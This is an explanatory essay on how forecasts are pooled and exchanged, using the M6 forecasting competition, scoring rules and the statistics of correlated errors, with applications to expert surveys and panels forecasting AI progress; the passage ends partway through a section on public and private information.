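# Information exchange and the wisdom of crowds: the M6 forecasting competition and expert forecasts of AI progress

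## Three ways in which forecasters' information is combined

Researchers have long looked for ways to combine what different forecasters know. They have done this in finance, economics and politics, and more recently in estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities and how dangerous it will be. Much of the evidence comes from forecasting competitions. M6, the sixth in a series that began in 1982, ran from early 2022 to early 2023. Its teams estimated how 100 stocks and exchange-traded funds (bundles of assets that trade like a single share) would perform against one another. *The M6 forecasting competition*, by the organisers Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), lists among the competition's findings "the value added by information exchange" and by the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a combined forecast to be more accurate than most of the forecasts in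 it.

Readers who take that finding at face value could apply it to AI, where surveys and panels collect experts' estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability, and analysts then combine the answers. M6 does not settle whether the experts should share more of what they know before their answers are combined, because the organisers' evidence under this heading consists of averages of forecasts that the teams submitted separately. *M6 competition*, a web page by the University of Nicosia, which hosted the event, also describes M6 as a place to "exchange knowledge and techniques", but nobody measured what the teams gained by doing so.

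### Pooling, exchange and shared sources

Pooling means combining forecasts into one after the forecasters have made them. In the classic example, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence to guess the weight of an ox, and the English scientist Francis Galton published a study of their guesses in 1907. Galton took the median, the guess with as many others above it as below. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) reports that the median overshot the true weight by less than 1 percent and that the mean had no error. The visitors, most of them probably butchers and farmers, did not need to talk to one another, because Galton combined their guesses afterwards.

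In information exchange, forecasters see one another's forecasts, evidence or arguments before they settle their own. Suppose two friends estimate the drive to an airport. One says 40 minutes and the other 60. The first asks why, hears that roadworks have closed a lane since Monday, and changes the estimate to 60. Averaging their original answers would have given 50, and they would have left too late. But talking can also make an estimate worse. If the second friend knows nothing about the road and says 60 only out of nervousness about missing the flight, the first may still give way, and the better estimate is lost.

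Forecasters can also rely on the same public source, which requires no analyst or conversation. For example, four colleagues might each put the chance of rain at Saturday's picnic at 70 percent after checking the same weather app. Their agreement adds no information beyond the app's forecast, and if the app is wrong, they will all be wrong. It would be much stronger evidence of rain if each had reached 70 percent from separate evidence.

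The three often occur together, which is one reason writers treat them as one, but they need different remedies. With a better averaging rule, the first friend still would not have known about the roadworks, and the four colleagues could not correct the app by talking to each other.

One public source that AI forecasters share is METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It publishes a "time horizon" for each leading model, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes human professionals, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, call the trend in this measure the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. When Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the same group, revised their forecasts that November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they started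 from another METR estimate, of how fast one company's AI research was moving. Forecasters elsewhere also read METR, so two groups that have never spoken could publish similar dates just because they use the same source.

### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage. A 70 percent chance of rain, for example, leaves a 30 percent chance of a dry day. M6 teams gave five such numbers for every asset, one for each fifth of the final ranking. An AI timeline usually spreads the probability over years. A forecaster might name the years by which the event has a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of having happened.

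Checking a forecaster's probabilities requires a long record, because one day's weather is not enough to tell whether 70 percent was the right chance of rain. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which they say 70 percent. Scorers commonly grade such a record by squared error, which is called the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70 percent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

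The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who correctly believes that rain has a 70 percent chance will earn the best score, on average, by saying 70 percent.

| Stated chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if dry | Average score when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

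Forecasters score best on average when they state their actual beliefs, and worse when they express more or less confidence than they have. M6 used a related score for ordered categories, the ranked probability score, which penalises a near miss less than a large one.

A score also separates two claims that tend to be confused because both are called the "wisdom of crowds". Siqueira Neto and Fontanari point out that some researchers use the phrase to mean that the group outperforms most of its members, and others that the group comes close to the truth. The first can hold without the second. Suppose a jar contains 100 sweets and five people guess 40, 50, 70, 140 and 150. The median guess, 70, is closer than any of the other four, but it is still off by 30 percent. Part of this success comes from arithmetic. If the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below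 the median, and if the truth lies below, the median is closer than every guess above. The median therefore does at least as well as half the group, however little the group knows. If the five had guessed 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, this would still have been true, but the median would have been off by 40 percent.

To measure how accurate crowds are without selecting only the successes, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari analyzed 15,455 forecasting contests from a quarterly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The survey asks economists, about 35 at a time, to predict figures such as unemployment and output. The economists do not see one another's answers. The group's error averaged about 20 percent, whether its forecast was the mean or the median of the individual answers. The average error was about 22 percent for a randomly chosen economist and about 15 percent for the winner of a contest.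 The median beat every participant in only 2.6 percent of the contests.

The results behind those averages varied widely. In 58 percent of contests the group came within 5 percent of the true value, and in 28 percent it missed by more than 10 percent. The authors suspect that much of the crowd's reputation comes from selective attention, because people retell the story of the ox and forget the less flattering cases. They mention an experiment in which a group guessed the length of a paper strip to within 1.8 percent, and another in which the group's guess at the number of pages in a book was wrong by 28.4 percent.

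This distinction matters for AI forecasts, because the median date in a survey of researchers may well be more accurate than the typical researcher's own guess and still be wrong by decades.

### Who forecasts AI progress

Surveys ask many researchers the same questions, and each answers alone. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and Katja Grace and colleagues have since surveyed thousands of researchers who had published AI papers. A panel questions the same people repeatedly. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.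 Tournaments add debate, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and specialists argued for months about the dangers of AI and other threats. On the open platforms Metaculus and Manifold, large numbers of volunteers enter forecasts, which the site combines through scoring rules or a market. Small specialist groups work more like research teams. Samotsvety consists of successful superforecasters with a particular interest in AI, and the AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, builds its own models of AI progress.

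These formats let forecasters exchange very different amounts of information. A survey respondent sees nobody else's answer, a Metaculus user can look up the community's current figure before entering a new one, and three colleagues in a specialist group can argue over every assumption. The groups' medians therefore reflect different mixtures of discussion and statistical aggregation, as well as different people.

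None of the groups has an obvious claim to authority. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". Researchers understand the techniques, but publishing papers on one kind of algorithm is poor training for judging trends across the field. Superforecasters are better at judging trends but understand the techniques less well. Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually keen on AI. The leaders of AI companies know most about the next generation of systems but have commercial reasons to talk it up.

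### How AI timelines differ from four-week returns

In M6, each team forecast 100 assets in each of 12 rounds, giving 1,200 scored outcomes over a year. Because assets move together, these count as fewer than 1,200 separate tests, but luck still matters much less than it would with a single outcome. Human-level AI can arrive only once. If it arrives in a year to which a forecaster gave a 5 percent chance, that alone won't show whether the forecaster judged badly or something unlikely happened. A single event is also a poor test of pooling, because the median will do at least as well as half the group on any one question, as in the example of the sweets.

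People who forecast AI progress can also wait much longer for feedback than the M6 teams did. M6 rounds lasted four weeks, and the organisers updated the public scores daily, so teams could see their standing and change their methods. Forecasters who expect human-level AI at mid-century get no such feedback for decades, although Lifland and colleagues, who now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, will learn fairly soon whether they were right. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) regard the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main defects. They add that prediction markets handle distant questions badly because traders' money stays locked up until the question is resolved.

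Forecasters can get quick feedback, as they did in M6, by asking about nearer milestones. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members how long a time horizon METR would report by the end of that year (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). But both 80,000 Hours and Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill at answering such questions necessarily carries over to unprecedented events.

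M6's outcomes were also beyond dispute, because closing prices fixed each asset's place in the ranking and the rules covered ties. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with broadly human-level ability, has no agreed test, and Sarma and colleagues describe eight definitions in current use. One requires systems that can do most economically valuable work, another systems that can carry out scientific research from hypothesis to experiment. Metaculus requires robotic skills, which 80,000 Hours considers too strict, but 80,000 Hours also considers the conditions too lax in other respects, because a system could meet them without being able to do most remote jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a detailed standard: a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly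 non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even so, its question will be settled by whether more than half of LEAP's own panelists agree, at some point before 2100, that such a system exists.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour. As 80,000 Hours remarks, occupations are just bundles of tasks, so a gap of that size is hard to justify. An analyst who pools answers to such questions may be averaging opinions about different events.

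Forecasts of catastrophe have a further problem that waiting cannot solve. If a forecaster believes that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, stating 10 percent should minimize the expected squared error. The error would be 0.01 if humanity survives and 0.81 if it does not, an average of 0.09, whereas stating zero would give an error of 0 or 1, an average of 0.10. But nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction. They can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of zero always scores best, however large the danger was.

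## What M6 measured and what it did not

M6 forecasts were much easier to score than forecasts of catastrophe. By the end of the competition, Makridakis and colleagues had a year of results from the 163 teams that had taken part since the first round. The results leave little doubt that the task was hard. They show less clearly whether combining forecasts helps, because the organisers picked some of the teams to average after seeing the final scores, and because averaging can improve a score even if nobody in the group knows anything useful.

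### The forecasting task

Fifty of the 100 assets were stocks from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The other 50 were exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that held assets such as foreign shares, bonds and gold. After a trial month, teams had 12 submission deadlines, one every fourth Sunday from 6 March 2022 to 8 January 2023. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return over the next four weeks would rank in each fifth, or quintile, of the 100 assets. They also gave each asset an investment weight, which counted towards a separate contest in building portfolios.

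Because only the ranking mattered, a team did not need to predict whether the market would rise or fall. If every asset lost money, the 20 that lost least would still make up the highest quintile.

Teams could use any data they liked, including news reports and paid services. If a team didn't submit a new forecast, the organisers scored its old one again. This became more common as the year went on. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted a new file for every round, and 39 never replaced their first. In the final round, 28 percent of the forecasts in use were new, including those from teams that had joined late. An average across teams therefore included many forecasts that were months old.

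### The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score (RPS) compares running totals. F₁ is the probability that a team gave to the lowest quintile, F₂ the probability that it gave to the lowest two together, and so on up to F₅, which is always 1. Q₁ is 1 if the asset landed in the lowest quintile and 0 if it did not, Q₂ is 1 if it landed in either of the lowest two, and so on. M6 took the average of the five squared differences:

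RPS = [(F₁ − Q₁)² + (F₂ − Q₂)² + (F₃ − Q₃)² + (F₄ − Q₄)² + (F₅ − Q₅)²] / 5

A perfect forecast scores 0. The last difference is always zero because every asset lands in one of the five quintiles. The usual formula divides by one less than the number of categories, as in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026), which scores forecasts of video-game matches. M6 divides by five instead of four, so its scores are a fifth lower than the usual formula would give, but percentage differences between teams are the same.

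Suppose a team gives each quintile a probability of 0.2. Its running totals are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the asset lands in the lowest quintile, the outcome's running totals (Q) are all 1, so the differences are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Their squares add up to 1.20, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.24. If the asset lands in the middle quintile, the same forecast scores only 0.08, because the differences are smaller, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

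| Forecast | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each quintile | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 60% for the highest, 10% for each of the others | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 100% for the highest | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |

The columns show where the asset landed, and the last column gives the average score if all five quintiles are equally likely. Unless there are ties, exactly 20 assets land in each quintile in every round. A team that gave all five quintiles equal probabilities for every asset would therefore score 0.16 whatever the market did. The organisers used this as their benchmark.

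The second row is the forecast for Google's parent company in the organisers' made-up example of a submission. It is a risky forecast, though it may look moderate. If the other four quintiles are equally likely, a team that makes such forecasts beats the benchmark only if the assets in question reach the highest quintile more than 40 percent of the time, which is more than twice as often as an asset picked at random.

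### How the teams did

Only 38 of the 163 teams (23.3 percent) scored better than the benchmark, which assigned equal probabilities. Another 25 submitted the benchmark itself, and the remaining 100 made their own forecasts but did no better than it. The median score was 0.162. The mean was much worse, at 0.179, because a minority of teams did very badly and none did very well. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (Vilar, 2024) gives the best team's score as 0.1565, about 2.2 percent below the benchmark.

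Three of the leading teams beat the benchmark in all 12 rounds. If each round had been a coin toss, a team would have had a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing this, so luck is a poor explanation for three such records among 138 teams. But their advantage was small, and fewer than 15 teams beat the benchmark in more than nine rounds.

Overconfidence explains much of the poor showing. Makridakis and colleagues took the 38 teams that had beaten the benchmark and compared their forecast probabilities with how often the outcomes occurred. When these teams gave an asset more than about a 30 percent chance of landing in a quintile, it landed there less often than they forecast, and the gap widened as the probability rose. Outcomes they gave almost no chance happened more often than they forecast. Since these were the most accurate teams, the others were probably even more overconfident.

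Vilar derives the condition under which a forecast that departs from the long-run average has a lower expected error than the average itself. Each departure adds to the expected error in proportion to its square, and reduces it only to the extent that the departures match the outcomes. The forecast therefore does better only if the covariance between its departures and the outcomes, which measures how far the two move together, is more than half the variance of the departures. For example, the 60 percent forecast is 40 points above the base rate of 20 percent, so the true frequency has to be more than 20 points above the base rate for the forecast to do better.

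### What the organisers averaged

The organisers set out ten hypotheses before turning to the results. The eighth was that an average of all the teams' submissions would outperform most of the teams. To test it, they excluded the 25 of 163 teams that had copied the benchmark and ranked the remaining 138 by their scores over the whole year. They averaged the forecasts of the top 5 percent, about seven teams, then those of the top 10 percent, the top 15 percent and so on, up to all 138. They scored each average as if a single team had submitted it.

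The average forecasts of the top 5, 10 and 15 percent of teams were more accurate than those of the best individual team. When the organisers ranked teams by combined forecasting and investment results instead, the average forecast of the top 40 percent was still about as accurate as the best forecaster. Every average beat the benchmark, including the average of all 138 teams, even though most of those teams' own forecasts did not.

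The organisers also averaged the teams' portfolios, which they judged by return relative to risk. Averages of the top 5 and 10 percent of teams again did better than the best team. But the averages beat the investment benchmark, an equal holding of all 100 assets, only after the organisers dropped the worst 20 percent of teams.

### Choosing the best teams afterwards

Forecasters could not have used the average of the top seven teams during the competition, because computing it for the first round in March 2022 required knowing which teams would lead the table in February 2023. Those teams were selected for their high scores, so it is unsurprising that their average forecast also scored well.

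Ranking teams by their final scores also selects for luck. If oil companies happen to do well one year, teams that favoured them for no good reason will finish near the top, and an average of the top teams will favour oil companies too. That average will look more accurate for that year than it would in the next. The best single team also owed its place partly to luck, so choosing them by their final scores overstates the accuracy of both the average and the best team. The published comparison between the two is hard to interpret because it does not show which is overstated more.

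A fairer test would choose the teams for each round by their scores in earlier rounds. The three unbroken records suggest that this might work reasonably well for the forecasts. Vilar's entry led the forecasting table after the first quarter and finished eighth, so the early ranking had some predictive value.

A good track record seems to have been less useful in the investment contest. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) tested a "Superstars" strategy, which followed the competitors with the best recent results, and another that followed those with the worst. It concluded that skill is difficult to identify among investment managers. *M6 investment challenge* (Staněk, 2025) found too little evidence that even the most extreme investment results were beyond what chance would produce among so many teams. An average of the most successful portfolios may therefore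 be largely an average of lucky ones. Choosing those portfolios requires hindsight, as does dropping the worst 20 percent, so M6 offers no investment average that beat the benchmark and could have been computed at the time.

The average of all 138 forecasts does not have this weakness, because it requires no ranking. The organisers could have calculated it on the evening of each deadline, before anyone knew the returns. They left out the teams that had copied the benchmark, but this cannot have changed whether the average beat the benchmark. With a squared-error score such as the RPS, a mixture of two forecasts is never worse than the weighted average of their separate scores, so mixing a forecast that scores below 0.16 with copies of the benchmark, which score exactly 0.16, still gives a score below 0.16. The all-team average is therefore the best evidence for pooling in M6, although it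 supports a weaker claim than the averages of the leaders. It shows that the whole crowd beat the benchmark, but not that the crowd beat its best member.

### Finding 4 and information exchange

The organisers' fourth main finding, about information exchange, rests on these averages. The word "exchange" appears in the finding's heading but not in the text below it, which compares the averages of the top teams with the best participant, compares larger averages with the benchmark, and describes what happened when the organisers averaged portfolios.

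The rules banned private exchange between teams. The organisers reasoned that two teams sharing information in private would amount to one competitor with two entries, and they disqualified teams when they had enough evidence of sharing. The ban makes M6 a better test of pooling because it helped keep the forecasts separate, but it also suppressed the most obvious form of exchange.

Participants could still exchange information legitimately. The organisers ran a public forum for asking questions and sharing ideas, code or information. The live leaderboard showed how well rival teams were doing, but not what they had forecast. Members of a team could also share information with each other. Teams could have up to five members, but about 80 percent of the 226 teams that entered at some point had only one, and only about 10 percent had more than two.

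The organisers did not test the effect of any of these channels. They could have compared the larger teams with people working alone, or checked whether forecasts became more alike after someone posted a method on the forum. But the results would have been uncertain, because people who form teams or post on forums may be more skilled or more committed to begin with. A convincing test would have been to show the other teams' forecasts to randomly chosen teams and withhold them from the rest.

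M6 was not set up to test information exchange between teams. Before it started, the International Institute of Forecasters published an announcement listing questions that the competition should help to answer. These were whether good results came from predicting returns, modelling uncertainty, optimising portfolios, using judgement or adjusting a strategy over time, and none concerned exchange between teams.

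Later publications do not appear to have filled the gap. The 2025 journal version by Makridakis and colleagues appeared in a special issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting* on M6. Its abstract repeats the claim about information exchange and mentions no test of it. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists 15 articles in the issue, and none of the titles refers to exchange between teams. The closest, *Unraveling the effect of engagement and consistency* (Kaltsounis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2025), studies how often teams updated their submissions and what they might have learned by doing so. But a team can learn from its own results, for example by revising its method after a bad month, without hearing from anyone else.

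### Gains that need no new information

Even if the M6 averages are taken as evidence for pooling forecasts, the organisers' scores do not show why pooling helped. The teams may have held different information that the average combined, or they may have been overconfident in different directions, so that averaging made the forecasts less extreme.

A small example shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose two teams know nothing about an asset, which is equally likely to land in any quintile, but one is certain it will land in the lowest and the other is certain it will land in the highest. The first team scores 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80 as the outcome goes from the lowest quintile to the highest, for an expected score of 0.40. The second team's scores run in the opposite order, so its expected score is also 0.40.

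Their average forecast gives a 50 percent chance to the lowest quintile, a 50 percent chance to the highest, and no chance to the three in between. The first four running totals of these probabilities are all 0.5, so each differs from the outcome's running total by 0.5 wherever the asset lands. The score is always (4 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.20. Neither team knew anything or learned anything from the other, so pooling halved the expected error only by making the forecast less confident.

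This pooled forecast is still worse than the benchmark because it rules out three quintiles for no reason. If five equally ignorant teams were each certain of a different quintile, their average forecast would give every quintile 20 percent and score 0.16, while the teams would score 0.32 on average. However many teams it has, a crowd that knows nothing can approach 0.16 by averaging but can get below it only by luck.

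The all-team average in M6 did get below 0.16, which suggests that the teams knew something, though it may not have been much and all of them may have known it. ETFs usually hold many assets, so their prices tend to move less than those of single companies. As a result, ETFs finish in the middle of the ranking more often, while individual stocks more often finish near the top or the bottom. De Vilmarest and Werge (2023), in *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting*, point out that a forecaster can use this pattern to beat the benchmark without any opinion about which assets will do well. They counted how often each type of asset landed in each quintile from 2015 to 2020 and proposed using those frequencies as the forecast.

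An example with invented numbers shows roughly how large this advantage could be. Suppose ETFs land in the middle quintile 30 percent of the time, in each of the lowest and highest quintiles 15 percent of the time, and in each of the other two 20 percent of the time. Since each quintile holds 20 assets, stocks must then land in the middle quintile 10 percent of the time and in each extreme quintile 25 percent of the time. A forecaster who knew only these frequencies would have an expected score of 0.158, which beats the benchmark by more than half as much as the best team did.

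Vilar's entry relied on the same regularity. It used only past prices of the 100 assets, combining the average record of each type of asset with each asset's own history, and scored 0.1573. Vilar concludes that improvements over the benchmark come from raising or lowering the probabilities of the lowest and highest quintiles together, with only a slight lean towards either. Such forecasts identify volatile assets but hardly help an investor decide whether to buy them.

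Makridakis, Spiliotis and Michailidis (2025) reach a similar conclusion about the teams in *Avoiding overconfidence*, finding that giving similar probabilities to opposite quintiles (the lowest and the highest, or the second and the fourth) can improve accuracy. For example, if a team gives the five quintiles 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent, from lowest to highest, and all five are equally likely, its expected score is 0.203. Averaging the opposite pairs changes the forecast to 22.5, 20, 15, 20 and 22.5 percent and lowers the expected score to 0.1605. This is the same as averaging the forecast with its mirror image, which the two ignorant teams did by accident and a forecaster can do alone.

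The published scores put rough limits on how much of the gain from averaging M6 forecasts could have come from reduced overconfidence. The mean team score was 0.179, where lower is better, and a team with that score could have improved by 0.019, to 0.16, just by switching to equal probabilities. The best individual team beat this equal-probability benchmark by only 0.0035. Only the averages of the top 5 to 15 percent of teams outperformed that team, so the average of all teams can have beaten the benchmark by at most 0.0035. A team with the mean score could therefore have achieved at least 84 percent of the all-team average's gain by switching to equal probabilities.

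A few teams with very poor scores push that figure up. The median team scored 0.162 and could have improved by only 0.002 by switching to equal probabilities. Measured from the median score, at least 36 percent of the gain required no information. Much of the rest may reflect the difference between ETFs and stocks, which any team could find in public price records.

The same doubt applies to the averages of the leading teams. The 38 teams that beat the benchmark were still overconfident, so averaging the best of them would also have made their forecasts less extreme, which could explain how seven good teams together outperformed the best one. The organisers could have tested this by making each team's forecasts less extreme before averaging them, by an amount estimated from earlier rounds. If the average still beat the corrected forecasts by a wide margin, the advantage would have to come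 from differences in the teams' errors or information, but if the margin almost disappeared, most of the crowd's original advantage would have come from reducing overconfidence.

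## Why averaging reduces error, and how correlation limits the gain

Averaging can improve a squared-error score such as M6's even when the forecasters know nothing, and a short piece of algebra shows by how much. Suppose several people forecast a quantity whose true value is T. Call one person's forecast x and the average of all the forecasts m. The person's error is the distance from their forecast to the average plus the distance from the average to the truth:

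x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − T)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Now average this over all the forecasters. The middle term disappears, because the forecasts above m and those below it differ from it by amounts that cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasters − spread of the forecasts

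The spread is the average squared distance between the forecasts and m. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari call this identity Page's diversity prediction theorem.

In the earlier example, five people guessed that a jar of 100 sweets held 40, 50, 70, 140 and 150. Their average squared error is 2,220, and subtracting the spread of 2,120 leaves 100. This matches the squared error of their mean guess, which is 90 and so off by 10. The second group guessed 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Its members were more accurate, with an average squared error of 1,800, but the spread of their guesses was only 200. That leaves 1,600, so their mean guess was off by 40.

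Siqueira Neto and Fontanari argue that a group should not simply seek as much disagreement as possible, because a change in the forecasts usually changes both the spread and the average squared error. If the person who guessed 40 in the first group had guessed 0 instead, the spread would have risen from 2,120 to 3,176, but the average squared error would have risen more, from 2,220 to 3,500, and the mean guess would have been off by 18 instead of 10. They report no meaningful correlation between the spread of economists' forecasts and the error of the group.

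### What the identity guarantees

Since the spread cannot be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the forecasters' average squared error. This holds for any group and any question, and also for Brier scores and ranked probability scores, which are built from squared differences. In the M6 example, the spread between the two ignorant teams' forecasts accounts for the whole improvement from 0.40 to 0.20.

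The identity does not guarantee that the average beats most of the forecasters, let alone the best one. If four people guess 100 sweets and the fifth guesses 200, the mean is 120, and four of the five people did better than the mean. In the survey contests that Siqueira Neto and Fontanari analyzed, the mean beat the majority of the economists 67 percent of the time and beat all of them 1.5 percent of the time.

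The guarantee is therefore most useful to someone who would otherwise pick a forecaster at random. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) shows that a simple average can lose its advantage when some forecasters are more likely to be picked than others. An employer who knows which of five analysts has the best record may do better to use that analyst's forecast than to average all five.

The identity does not make the average accurate either. Averaging cancelled only about 2 points of the typical economist's 22 percent error. Percentage errors like these cancel only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If everyone is too low, the average is too low by the average of their errors, so most of the economists' error must have been on the same side of the truth. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) give a likely reason in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than 50 years of research.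 Forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods, so their forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth.

### Correlated errors

The identity can be applied to a question only once the answer is known, so predicting how much averaging will help requires an assumption about how the forecasters' errors are related. Suppose n forecasters answer many questions, each forecaster's errors average zero and have variance s², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. If r is 0, knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, they all make the same error every time.

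The variance of the sum of their errors contains n terms of s², one for each forecaster, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

error variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. If r is 0.3, the average of a million forecasts still has 30 percent of the error variance of a single forecast.

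If the errors were independent, the average of k forecasters would have an error variance of s²/k. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the number of independent forecasters who would be as accurate as the actual group:

equivalent number of independent forecasters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 forecasters with a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
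|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), who studied how much a decision-maker learns from several experts with related errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They describe the upper limits as "remarkably low". However many forecasters join, the equivalent number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1/r, which is 10 for a correlation of only 0.1. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) expressed the same result as the gain from adding one more correlated expert, which is usually very small. At a correlation of 0.3, a second forecaster reduces the error variance by 35 percent, but an eleventh reduces it by less than 2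 percent.

Correlation also makes a survey look more precise than it is. Suppose 100 researchers each name a year for some AI milestone, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 years and a correlation of 0.3. Their answers will have a standard deviation of only about 8.4 years, because the error they share does not make their answers differ. An analyst who treats the answers as independent will divide 8.4 by 10, the square root of 100, and report a standard error of about 0.8 years for the average, when the correct figure is 5.5 years.

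### How correlated experts are

*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects correlations between experts' judgments in several fields. In one study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Broomell and Budescu conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile.

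These figures are correlations between forecasts, but the formula needs correlations between errors, so they do not quite support that conclusion. The readings of two thermometers on the same street could have a correlation of 0.9 over a year because both follow the weather, even if their errors were unrelated. Averaging the readings would then halve the error variance. Estimating the correlation between forecasters' errors requires a record of their forecasts on questions with known answers.

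Broomell and Budescu also model why experts agree. In their model, each expert's opinion is a weighted combination of the available clues plus some random error. Experts agree more if they give the clues similar weights, but the most important factor is how closely the clues are related. Two doctors who rely on different tests will still agree if the tests usually give the same result. Random error makes experts agree less, so careful experts tend to agree more than careless ones. Agreement alone is therefore no reason to distrust experts.

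The formula suggests choosing whom to consult by how correlated their errors are with one's own, as well as by their accuracy. Suppose a forecaster whose errors have a variance of 1 wants a partner. One candidate is equally accurate, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the forecaster's. The other is less accurate, with an error variance of 1.5, but their errors are uncorrelated with the forecaster's. Averaging with the first candidate gives an error variance of 0.9 and averaging with the second gives 0.625, so the less accurate candidate is the better partner.

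Errors can also become correlated when people share their estimates. In an experiment with 600 people, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026, *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*) found that groups stayed at a wrong value for longer when distorted estimates entered a shared record than when each reader saw a separate distortion.

### A bias that everyone shares

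So far each forecaster's errors have averaged zero over many questions. If all the forecasters also have the same bias b, meaning that they are too high by b on average, the expected squared error of their average becomes:

b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The first term does not depend on the number of forecasters, so averaging does not reduce the bias, even if the rest of their errors are independent. Suppose AI researchers' predicted dates for a milestone are ten years too late on average, and their individual errors around that bias are independent, with a standard deviation of 15 years. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 18 years for one researcher, 10.1 years for the average of 100, and 10.0 years for the average of 10,000.

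A shared bias stays the same from one question to the next, while correlated error varies. Economists who all rely on a misleading statistic may be too optimistic one quarter and too pessimistic the next, which is correlated error. If they are too optimistic by a similar amount every quarter, they share a bias, and an analyst with a long enough record can measure it and subtract it. For an event that happens only once, such as the arrival of human-level AI, nobody can tell the two apart, and neither widens the spread of the forecasts.

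Many accounts of the wisdom of crowds assume that people share no bias, so their errors scatter evenly around the truth and cancel out. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari point out that if this were so, one person could get the same benefit by making many independent guesses. They also reason that more lopsided sets of forecasts would then have larger group errors, but they found no meaningful relationship between the two. This is weak evidence against cancellation, because forecasts can be perfectly symmetrical around the wrong number. But it does suggest that an analyst cannot spot a bad group forecast from the shape of the distribution of individual forecasts.

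### Public and private information

Suppose ten forecasters estimate the same quantity. All of them have read the same public report, and each also has one piece of private evidence. Each of these eleven signals equals the truth plus an independent error with variance 1. Each forecaster's two signals are equally reliable, so the forecaster should average them, which gives a forecast with an error variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

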